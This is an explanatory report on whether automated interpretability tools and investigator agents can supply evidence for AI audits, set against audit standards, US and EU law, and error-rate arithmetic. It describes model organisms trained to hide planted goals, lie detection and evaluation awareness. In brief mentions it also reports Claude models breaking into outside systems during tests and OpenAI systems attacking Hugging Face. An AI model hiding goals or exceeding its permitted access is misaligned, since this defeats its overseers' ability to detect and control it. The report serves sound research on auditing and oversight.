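# Can automated interpretability suites provide the evidence AI audits need?

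## Interpretability suites and AI audits

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. Researchers examine the numbers a model computes to produce an answer, not just the answer itself. An AI audit is an independent examination of a model and the company responsible for it. An interpretability suite is a set of automated tests of a model's internals that an auditor could run on any new model and cite as evidence.

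Suppose an auditor runs an automated interpretability suite overnight, and no test finds any sign of lying, dangerous knowledge or a hidden goal. The auditor must then sign a statement about the model that investors and insurers will rely on. They want to read that the model has no hidden goals, but that could be false even though the tests found none. Reporting only that the tests found nothing would be accurate but give them little information. This section examines what the auditor may sign.

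Developers already publish statements of the stronger kind. *Risk Report* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" and bases this partly on the company's own alignment assessment. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The claim covers only misalignment that is unknown, severe and pervasive, and the report makes a separate claim about misalignment that appears only in some contexts. After Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment that severe.

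A suite would look for deception, dangerous knowledge and hidden goals, which are three different kinds of thing. Deception is an event in which a model tells someone something it internally represents as false. Dangerous knowledge is a capacity, such as knowing how to build a weapon, that a model can have without ever showing it. A hidden goal is a disposition to pursue an undisclosed end, perhaps only when circumstances favor it.

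### What the tools take in and give out

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta that auditing researchers often use, has 80 layers and 8,192 activations per token at each layer, so a conversation of 100 tokens produces about 65 million of them. A single activation seldom means much by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that models often represent a concept as a direction, which is a particular weighted combination of many activations, though some concepts take more complicated shapes.

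One example illustrates all the tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) planted fourteen hidden behaviours in test models, one of which is trying to make users emotionally attached to the model. Suppose an auditor asks a model with this behaviour whether it has any undisclosed goals, and it replies that it only wants to help. A black-box test uses only inputs and outputs, such as this question and reply, while a white-box test can also use the activations behind the reply.

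The simplest white-box tool is the probe, a small classifier. It takes in one list of activations, say from the last token of the denial, and gives out one number. A linear probe computes

score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w a list of learned weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The weights come from labelled examples, here activations from honest answers and from lies. If the denial scores 0.93 and the auditor has set the alarm at 0.5, the test flags it. Such a score shows that something associated with lying in the examples is readable from the activations. Whether the model makes any use of that information is another matter, and the probe may have picked up a feature that merely accompanied the lies, such as a tone or a topic. One check is to train a second probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well,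 the first probe's accuracy says little about lying. Barez and colleagues recommend probes for triage and for generating hypotheses, and list evaluating a model's safety among the inappropriate uses.

A probe needs someone to decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, takes in the same activations and gives out a list of whatever concepts it can separate. It is a network with two halves. An encoder turns h into a much longer list z, in which almost every entry is zero, and a decoder D rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

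‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity in z, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of z is a feature. For the denial, a few dozen of the many thousands of features might be active, including perhaps "emotional dependence" and "keeping a secret". These labels come from a separate step, in which a language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and proposes a description. A second model then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on new text, and a close match with the actual activity supports the label. The auditor therefore relies on the labelling as well as the SAE, and if the SAE has learned no feature for a concept, that concept will be missing from the list.

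The logit lens applies a model's last step to activations from a middle layer. In that step, the model normally multiplies its final activations by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, which it uses to choose the next token. The result is a ranked list of tokens, roughly what the model would output if it stopped at the middle layer. For the activations behind the denial, "attached" might rank high. The method needs no training, so it takes little compute. But middle layers may hold information in a format that the last step cannot decode, and a goal that takes a sentence to state is hard to express as a list of single tokens.

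Steering vectors change the activations instead of reading them. The auditor averages the activations from honest answers, subtracts the average from dishonest ones, and adds a multiple of the difference v to the activations while the model is answering:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. The steered model gives a second answer, which the auditor can compare with the first. If the steered model says that it wants users to depend on it, the auditor has only a lead, because Sheshadri and colleagues saw models steered towards honesty admit to misalignment they did not have.

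The activation oracle, finally, gives its output in plain language. It is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of the models under study on about a million examples. Some examples asked about the instructions a model had received, some put yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to predict the words before or after a passage from the passage's activations. To use the oracle, the auditor writes a prompt with placeholder symbols followed by a question. The software then adds the target model's activations v to the oracle's own activations h at each placeholder, scaled to the same size:

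h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The paper's opening example uses a model that gives hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle uses the model's activations to identify both the word, "tree", and the aim of the game. In the case of the denial, the auditor could ask the oracle what the assistant is trying to achieve.

Narrow questions make an oracle's answers easier to score. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The researchers present the two options in both orders, in case the oracle favours whichever comes last, and measure how strongly it favours each. Open questions can produce vaguer answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites safety tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle can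 also fail to report a concept that is present in the activations, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) separates the concept's presence from the oracle's ability to put it into words. Barez and colleagues warn that an oracle could reconstruct the text the target model was reading and guess from that, so its answer would be a black-box judgement that looks like a white-box one.

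### From a fixed battery to a full investigation

A push-button suite is a fixed set of automated interpretability tests that runs the same way on every model, with little or no investigator judgement. In the overnight case, it would run the model on the same few hundred questions, record activations at the same layers, apply the same probes and oracle questions, and compare each score with a preset threshold. The people who built the suite made their judgements before they had seen this model.

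An investigator agent is further along the scale. It is an AI system that audits another model by choosing and running tools itself. *AuditBench* uses Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, as its agent. The agent talks to the target and calls a tool when it sees a use for one. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model checks whether any of them is right. Some of the agent's tools are themselves small fixed batteries. For instance, the SAE tool runs 50 generic prompts, collects the 50 most active features at each token, and drops the positions where the features share no theme. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), requesting interpretability output uses up two of the agent's turns, so the agent has to decide whether the output is worth two turns.

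A human team with full access is at the far end of the range. Its members can examine the training process as well as the activations, read governance records, interview staff, and devise a new test when an earlier one gives an odd result.

Tools further along this scale are better able to follow a lead but less repeatable. In one *AuditBench* case, the SAE tool showed features related to AI governance, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the model's planted hostility to regulation emerged. A push-button suite would have printed the features and stopped. But an agent's results can also depend on the materials it is given, a source of variation that a fixed battery of tests avoids. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested Petri, an automated auditor that works through conversation, and found that it sometimes elicited less of the target behaviour when given a codebase.

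Much of the routine work is now automated. In the workflow Barez and colleagues set out, software extracts candidate features, ranks them, drafts explanations, runs consistency checks and compiles a report. People define the scope, inspect a sample of the explanations, investigate failures and interpret the findings.

Anthropic has partly automated its use of interpretability tools in model assessments. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 uses an AI investigator with interpretability tools to review each test transcript. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for a particular internal state, such as treating the situation as a test. A score of 1 means that the state is absent from the readouts, and 6 or more means that the readouts tie it to a concrete choice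 the model made. The company reports the share of transcripts that score 6 or more. The scale is fixed, but the investigator still has to interpret the readouts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding model, Mythos 5.1, places the white-box analyses under the reliability of the alignment assessment, which suggests that they supplement the behavioural tests.

### Audits, model organisms and auditing games

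"Audit" has a stricter meaning than "test". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is to provide assurance that the organisation's information is accurate or that it meets a relevant standard. In a third-party audit, the auditor is independent of the company. The paper distinguishes evaluation, which measures some property of a model or an organisation, from verification, which confirms a particular claim. It recommends that an audit of a leading developer do both, with deep access to non-public information.

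Assurance is the degree of confidence an auditor's conclusion is meant to give its readers. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on what the company supplies, while at the highest the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. An interpretability suite would contribute to the evaluation half of this work, but it could not establish, for example, that the model the company handed over is the one its customers use.

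Most outside checks today rely on much less information. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, assessed Mythos 5.2 using the model's programming interface and some information from Anthropic. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. METR's conclusion is correspondingly guarded. It is uncertain, but thinks the model is unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. An ordinary programming interface does not expose activations, so an outside auditor would need more access to use an interpretability suite, whatever the law requires.

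To test whether a tool works, researchers need models whose hidden flaws they already know. They can make such models, called model organisms, by training a chosen flaw into them. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 model organisms. They trained some on conversations that display the hidden behaviour and others on invented documents that describe it, and then trained all of them not to disclose it.

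In an auditing game, investigators look for a planted flaw without knowing what it is. Human investigators can play only once per flaw, because afterwards they know the answer. Agents can repeat the game, and the *AuditBench* agent made 16 attempts for every combination of model and tool. Good scores still need careful interpretation, because *AuditBench* acknowledges that a flaw researchers add with a short burst of extra training may be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training.

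### Counting a tool's errors

Researchers can count a suite's mistakes in an auditing game because they know which models have a hidden goal. In a hypothetical example, a suite examines 200 models, 40 of which have a planted hidden goal.

| | Suite flags the model | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| No hidden goal | 16 | 144 | 160 |

The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of real problems that the suite fails to flag, here 10 of 40, or 25%. The share it does flag, 75%, is the sensitivity, which many papers call recall. The false positive rate is the share of sound models that the suite flags, here 16 of 160, or 10%.

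Plain accuracy would be 87%, since the suite is right about 174 of the 200 models. This overstates the suite's performance, because a suite that cleared every model would score 80% when most of the models are sound. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the detection rate on bad models with the clearance rate on good ones. Here it is the average of 75% and 90%, or 82.5%, while a suite that clears every model gets 50%, the same as guessing.

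All these figures depend on the score threshold the auditor sets for flagging a model. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose three models with hidden goals score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two sound models score 0.5 and 0.2. The bad model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. An auditor still has to pick a threshold. At 0.6, the test misses one of the three bad models and flags neither sound one. At 0.3, it catches all three but wrongly flags one sound model. The AUROC is 0.83 in both cases, so readers cannot use it to work out how many bad models a given suite would miss.

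A probe's AUROC also usually describes single statements or conversations, whereas an auditor has to sign off on a whole model. A low miss rate on statements does not directly imply a low miss rate on models. Auditing games are closer to what an audit needs because they score one model at a time. But all 56 models in *AuditBench* have a hidden behavior, so the agent's success rate there is a kind of sensitivity, with no corresponding false positive rate.

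## What audit standards and AI laws ask of evidence

Financial auditors routinely give an opinion on a company's accounts after checking only a fraction of its transactions, which may number in the millions each year at a large company. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board writes the auditing rules that many countries use. Its description of good evidence applies fairly well to an interpretability suite.

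### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

International Standard on Auditing 500 (ISA 500) requires auditors to obtain "sufficient appropriate audit evidence". Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence and appropriateness to its quality. Auditors need more evidence when the risk of a serious misstatement is higher, and less when the evidence is better. Under the standard, however, more evidence may not make up for poor quality. For example, an auditor who uses a weak probe may not get adequate evidence by running it on ten times as many conversations.

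The quality of evidence has two parts, relevance and reliability. Evidence is relevant if it bears on the statement the auditor is testing. In an example from ISA 500, an auditor can examine the debts in a company's books to find out whether the company has overstated them. The same check is irrelevant to whether the company has understated its debts, because a missing debt is not in the books. To test for that, the auditor has to look at other evidence, such as payments the company made after the end of the year or statements from its suppliers. A lie probe can be irrelevant in much the same way. If the auditor runs it only on conversations in which the model has no reason to lie, low scores are weak evidence of what the model does when it has something to gain.

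The reliability of audit evidence depends on its source and how the auditor obtained it. Under ISA 500, evidence from an independent outside source is generally more reliable than evidence from the audited company, and direct observation is more reliable than inference. Interpretability evidence involves both observation and inference, because an auditor who extracts activations from a model observes them directly but has to infer from them whether the model is lying. If the developer runs the suite and hands over the scores, the auditor also needs evidence that the scores are accurate and complete.

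Under ISA 500, questioning a company's staff may well uncover a misstatement, but their answers alone ordinarily cannot show that there is none. Asking a model whether it has a hidden goal has the same limitation. So does asking an activation oracle, unless someone has established how often the oracle misses hidden goals.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance about matters other than past financial statements, such as whether a company has complied with a law. It is the closest existing standard to what an AI auditor would need. It allows two degrees of confidence.

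For reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. The auditor states the conclusion in positive form, that in their opinion the company complied with the law in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a greater risk of being wrong. The auditor states this conclusion in negative form, that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the company broke the law. Even for limited assurance, the standard requires the auditor to plan enough work to give readers a meaningful level of assurance.

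A client may instead want an auditor only to carry out certain checks. A separate standard, ISRS 4400, covers this service, which accountants call agreed-upon procedures. The auditor reports the checks and the findings but gives no assurance.

ISAE 3000 also requires suitable criteria, meaning benchmarks that different auditors could apply to the same facts with reasonably consistent results. This requirement is hard to meet for a statement about hidden goals. Two auditors might disagree over whether a model that flatters its users has a goal of pleasing them or merely a habit, and no test could settle this until they agreed on a definition of a goal. Dangerous knowledge is easier to define, because an auditor can specify the tasks a model should be unable to help with.

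Neither ISA 500 nor ISAE 3000 sets a number for an acceptably low risk. Both leave it to the auditor's professional judgement. Financial auditors draw on long experience of errors and frauds that later came to light, but auditors of AI models have far less experience of that kind.

### Foundational validity

Forensic science also relied on professional judgement for decades. In 2016, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, reviewed the methods that crime laboratories use to match fingerprints, bullets, bite marks and other traces to a source. It set a test called foundational validity. To pass, a method needs empirical studies that measure its repeatability (whether the same examiner gets the same result again), reproducibility (whether different examiners agree) and accuracy, and show that each is good enough for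 the method's intended use. The council did not accept examiners' experience or confidence as a substitute for these studies.

For methods that depend on an examiner's judgement, the council wanted studies in which many examiners judge many samples that resemble those in real cases. The researchers know the true source of each sample and count the examiners' mistakes.

A method could pass with an error rate that many jurors would find surprisingly high. The council cited two fingerprint studies. The FBI's data were compatible with a false match rate as high as 1 in 306, and the Miami-Dade police's data with a rate as high as 1 in 18. The council still found fingerprint analysis foundationally valid because researchers had measured its errors, and it wanted examiners to disclose the error rates in court. Firearms analysis fell short at the time because it had only one suitable study, and bite-mark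 analysis was far from passing.

The US Department of Justice disputed the test in a 2021 statement, rejecting the idea that only studies of this design can validate a method or establish its error rate. A defender of interpretability tools could argue similarly, citing experiments in which changing a model's activations changes its behaviour as the tool's account predicts. Such experiments can show that a tool detects something real in the model. They are less helpful when the tool finds no problem, because the auditor then needs to know how often it misses problems that exist.

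Auditing games are the closest thing in AI to the council's studies. To meet the council's test, they would have to include sound models as well as flawed ones, and the planted flaws would have to resemble those that arise in ordinary training.

### Three claims an auditor might sign

Auditors looking for a property X, such as a hidden goal, could report "we found X", "we ran these tests and found nothing", or "the model does not have X". Each claim needs different evidence.

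The claim "We found X" needs the smallest amount of evidence, because one well-supported instance is enough. The main danger is a false alarm. Given the false confessions in *AuditBench*, a steered model's confession would not be enough by itself. The auditor would want corroboration, such as transcripts in which the model pursues the goal, or training data that would have taught it. The false positive rate of the tool that supplied the first lead hardly matters if the corroboration is strong, but the auditor needs to know it if the tool's output is the only evidence.

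"We ran these tests and found nothing" describes the auditor's own work, and it is true as long as the auditor accurately records the tests, including the prompts, the alarm thresholds and any results set aside. Such a statement is a report of agreed-upon procedures and gives readers no assurance about X. To give limited assurance by stating that nothing has come to their attention, the auditor must also have good reason to think that the tests would have caught a meaningful share of serious cases. That requires at least a rough idea of the tests' sensitivity.

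The claim that a model does not have X calls for reasonable assurance and is by far the hardest to support. The auditor needs a definition of X that other auditors could apply, and tests for the different forms X might take. The tests also need a low miss rate, measured on models similar enough to the audited model. A suite that reliably detects one type of planted goal could support the claim that a model has no goals of that type, but not that it has no hidden goals at all.

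These requirements still apply when a claim is stated as a probability. Anthropic's "very unlikely" is still a claim of absence, though it allows for some doubt. How much a clean result should reduce that doubt depends on how often the tests miss a real problem.

### AI Assurance Levels

An auditor's confidence also depends on how much the auditor has to rely on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would show readers how much the auditor relied on it.

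At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on the company's information and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. An auditor could report how one version of a model behaved in certain tests, assuming that the company described the model accurately. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced AI in general and call it the peak of current practice. They say most outside assessors work from public information and public products. Those with more access usually work under individually negotiated contracts, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Anthropic's right to edit METR's assessment of Mythos 5.2 is an example of this influence.

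AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. The auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risk across the whole company. The auditor's conclusion could therefore cover how the company makes safety decisions or uses unreleased models.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 would require the auditor to take even less for granted. Brundage and colleagues think neither the technology nor the organisations are ready for these levels. A company might, for example, conceal a second model or alter the records it hands over. The auditor would need ways to detect this that do not depend on the company's cooperation but still protect its trade secrets. The paper proposes a research programme to develop suitable methods, along with early trials at leading companies.

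AAL-4 would rule out deception by the company, but a model could deceive both the company and the auditor. An auditor might establish beyond doubt that the company supplied the right model and complete records, then run a suite that misses half of all hidden goals. A clean result would be weak evidence even though the company had been honest. Auditors therefore need to disclose the error rates of their tests as well as the audit's assurance level.

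Some of the paper's other recommendations favour a push-button suite. It recommends that audit procedures be automated and reproducible wherever feasible, and that findings lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. An auditor could easily rerun a fixed suite after every update to a model. But the paper also recommends that auditors be free to change their methods when new issues emerge, and it warns against letting audits become a checkbox exercise.

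### The FRONTIER Act

Lawmakers are deciding what outside auditors must conclude while the methods are still unsettled. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says reliable evaluations are notoriously hard to build and finds little agreement about the key risks.

The most detailed American proposal is H.R. 9925, a bill that does not yet impose duties on anyone. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee session on the bill in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing models, after an incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language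 to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September no AI bill that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two kinds of outside review for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
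|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Reviewer | A competent third party with no financial interest in the company | An organisation with a federal licence |
| Frequency | Every year | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
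| Conclusion | Whether the company has substantially complied with its own published safety framework | Whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate |
| Access | Materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the assessment |
| Signature | The lead auditor certifies the results | The lead partner certifies that the report is accurate and omits nothing material |

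The compliance audit covers the company's conduct. If a company promised in its framework to run an interpretability suite before every release, the auditor would only have to check that it had done so, not whether the suite could have found anything. A company that kept this promise could therefore pass even if its suite missed most hidden goals.

Independent verification requires much stronger evidence. The safeguards must achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model evades its developer's control and thereby contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The verifier must consider the probability and size of both the benefits and the risks. After the company responds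 to a report, the verifier must sign an opinion on whether the response is adequate to "ensure" acceptable mitigation. A statement that the tests found nothing would not be enough for that opinion, because the verifier would need to judge how likely the model is to have a dangerous capability or goal, which comes close to claiming that it does not.

The bill's audit and verification provisions do not mention interpretability or activations, and they do not require measuring error rates. The bill does mention model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but mainly as something to protect from theft and tampering. An auditor could argue that "systems" includes a model's internals if the audit reasonably requires them. A company could reply that it did not promise to test internals in its framework and that a compliance audit does not need them.

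Regulators could add a requirement for error rates later. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for verifiers' assessments. Licence applicants would have to submit their proposed "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies", and the Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate. This review would be a natural point to ask for a suite's miss rate. Verifiers would also have to describe their methods and any limits on their ability to assess the company. The Under Secretary could order a further assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings.

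Verifiers would have mixed incentives to find out what their tests miss. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice. But the bill would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Accounting firms have more to fear from a bad opinion. Arthur Andersen collapsed because it had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron.

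OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the independent audits. This is the first time it has backed such a federal requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. Records also matter for interpretability, because an auditor who arrives months after an incident can recompute a model's activations only if the company has kept that version of the model and the text it was processing.

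### State laws

Illinois has gone further than Congress with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which became law in 2026 and requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that the law also sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results. According to the Coalition, such auditors need to see a developer's internal systems to verify its safety protocols and legal compliance. The Coalition's account doesn't cover tests of a model's internals or error rates. In that account, as in the federal compliance audit, the auditor reaches a conclusion about the company's conduct.

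California and Virginia have first addressed who audits AI. The Transparency Coalition reports that California's SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups that will develop standards and procedures for verification organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a bill. These measures do not themselves specify what an auditor should conclude about a model, but the California working groups could require measured error rates, as the President's advisers wanted for forensic methods.

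California's earlier law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and does not require an audit. Large developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law does not give these evaluators a right of access, prescribe a conclusion for them to reach, or require interpretability results or error rates. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

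The federal bill could undo some of this. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in several areas, including third-party audits for catastrophic risk. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the statutes this clause targets. If Congress passed the bill in this form, the standard of evidence for these audits would depend largely on the Under Secretary's regulations.

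### The White House accord

The earliest deadline for hiring auditors comes from an accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the White House in September 2026. On 3 December they agreed on dates for carrying it out, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors. The accord is nonbinding, according to a report from the news site Semafor quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

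*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The list does not specify what the auditor must conclude, what access the auditor will have or when the auditor must finish, and it does not mention model internals or error rates.

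A company could therefore meet the hiring deadline with almost any contract. It could hire an auditor to run a fixed suite and report the results, or to investigate for a year with full access to its models and staff. The controls an auditor might check would also be unfinished, because their minimum standards are due a month after that deadline.

### The European Commission's powers

Under the European Union's AI Act, a public authority, the European Commission, has the power to examine general-purpose models. It has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market.

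Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model to check whether the provider is complying with the Act when the provider's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work and request access to the model through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That phrase is broad enough that the Commission could reasonably ask for activations, though the article does not mention them. An expert could then run an interpretability suite without relying on scores from the provider.

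The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to assess and mitigate the risks. An automated interpretability suite might one day count as such a tool. The Act does not require a finding that a model has no hidden goals or dangerous knowledge, and it sets no maximum error rate. However, an annex requires these providers to document their evaluation criteria, metrics and method for identifying limitations. A provider that cited a suite's clean results could report the suite's miss rate in that documentation, though the annex does not expressly require it.

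## What a clean test result proves

After a clean result, an auditor still needs to know how likely the model is to be bad, meaning that it has the property the suite looks for, such as a hidden goal. That probability depends on the suite's error rates and on the prior, which is how likely the model seemed to be bad before testing.

### Bayes' rule

Suppose 10% of advanced models have hidden goals. This figure is only illustrative, because nobody knows the real share. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would have hidden goals. A test with a sensitivity of 73% and a false positive rate of 1% would miss 27 of those and clear 891 of the other 900. Of the 918 models with clean results, 27, or 2.9%, would have hidden goals.

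Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any set of rates:

P(bad | clean) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

where π is the prior, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. The table shows the chance that a model is bad after a clean result, for three tests and three priors. The error rates come from experiments on detecting deception, which the next section describes.

| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Prior 1% | Prior 10% | Prior 50% |
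|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 3% | 0.06% | 0.7% | 5.8% |
| 73% | 1% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 21% |
| 50% | 20% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 38% |

If the auditor starts with a 10% prior that the model is bad, a clean result from the 50% test hardly changes their view. If they start at 50%, there is still more than a 5% chance that the model is bad even after a clean result from the 94% test.

The interpretation of a medical screening result depends on the prior in the same way. According to *Screening for Alcohol Problems*, a negative result on one questionnaire leaves a 2% chance of at-risk drinking if 10% of the population are at-risk drinkers, and a 4% chance if 20% are. Doctors can estimate how common at-risk drinking is from surveys, but AI auditors have no comparable figure. They could instead publish the likelihood ratio, (1 − s)/(1 − f), which is the factor by which a clean result multiplies the odds that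 a model is bad. Readers could apply it to their own priors.

The likelihood ratio also shows why a high detection rate is not enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two procedures that each catch 90% of unsafe models. The first also flags 10% of safe models, and the second flags 85% of them. If the prior probability that a model is unsafe is 10%, a clean result would lower it to 1.2% with the first procedure and 6.9% with the second.

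The acceptable chance of releasing a bad model depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Under Kaur's rule, if releasing a bad model is 100 times as harmful as needlessly delaying a sound one, the developer should release only when the odds of a bad model are below 1 to 100. If the prior chance that the model is bad is 10%, a test with a 3% false positive rate would need a sensitivity of about 91% to meet that threshold. If a bad release is 1,000 times as harmful, the required sensitivity is just over 99%.

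### How many test cases a miss rate needs

Measuring a sensitivity that high requires many models known to be bad, which Kaur calls positive controls. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build these models but almost never report how many of them a procedure catches.

Suppose a suite catches every one of n bad models. If its true sensitivity were s, the chance of such an unbroken run would be sⁿ. To claim a sensitivity of at least 95% with 95% confidence, the auditor needs a run so long that a suite with a sensitivity of 95% or less would produce it at most 5% of the time:

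0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The suite therefore has to catch 59 bad models in a row. If it misses one, it has to catch 92 out of 93. To support a claim of 99% sensitivity, it has to catch 299 in a row.

Tests on fewer models support much weaker claims. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 model organisms to test lie detectors. If a detector caught all 13, the auditor could claim with 95% confidence only that its sensitivity was at least 0.05^(1/13), or about 79%. At a sensitivity of 79%, with a 3% false positive rate and a 10% prior probability that the model is bad, a clean result would leave a 2.3% chance that it is bad. If the detector's true sensitivity were 100%, matching its test score, a clean result would rule out a bad model.

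Even the 79% figure holds only if the 13 results are independent, and they may not be. The 13 organisms have only seven kinds of hidden behaviour, and Cooney and colleagues trained them all on two closely related base models. Larger collections have the same problem: the 56 *AuditBench* models share fourteen behaviours. If the results were independent, catching all 56 would support a claim of about 95% sensitivity. But if a suite that catches one model with a given behaviour always catches the others, there are only fourteen independent results, which support a claim of about 81%. Repeating the test on the same models would measure sensitivity on those models more precisely, but it would not add new cases.

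### Tests that miss the same models

An auditor might try to compensate for a weak test by adding others. Suppose a suite has five tests, each of which misses half of all bad models, and the auditor clears a model only if all five are clean. If the tests' errors are independent, the chance that all five miss a bad model is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If they all miss the same models, the suite still misses 50%, the same as a single test. If good models always pass, a clean result would lower a 10% prior probability that the model is bad to 0.3% when the errors are independent, but only to 5.3% when the tests all miss the same models.

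A shared blind spot matters even if it is fairly small. Suppose every test misses the same 20% of bad models, and the tests err independently on the rest. If each test misses half of all bad models, the five together would miss about 21%. Adding more tests of the same kind could not bring that below 20%.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about safety techniques. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, and 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated.

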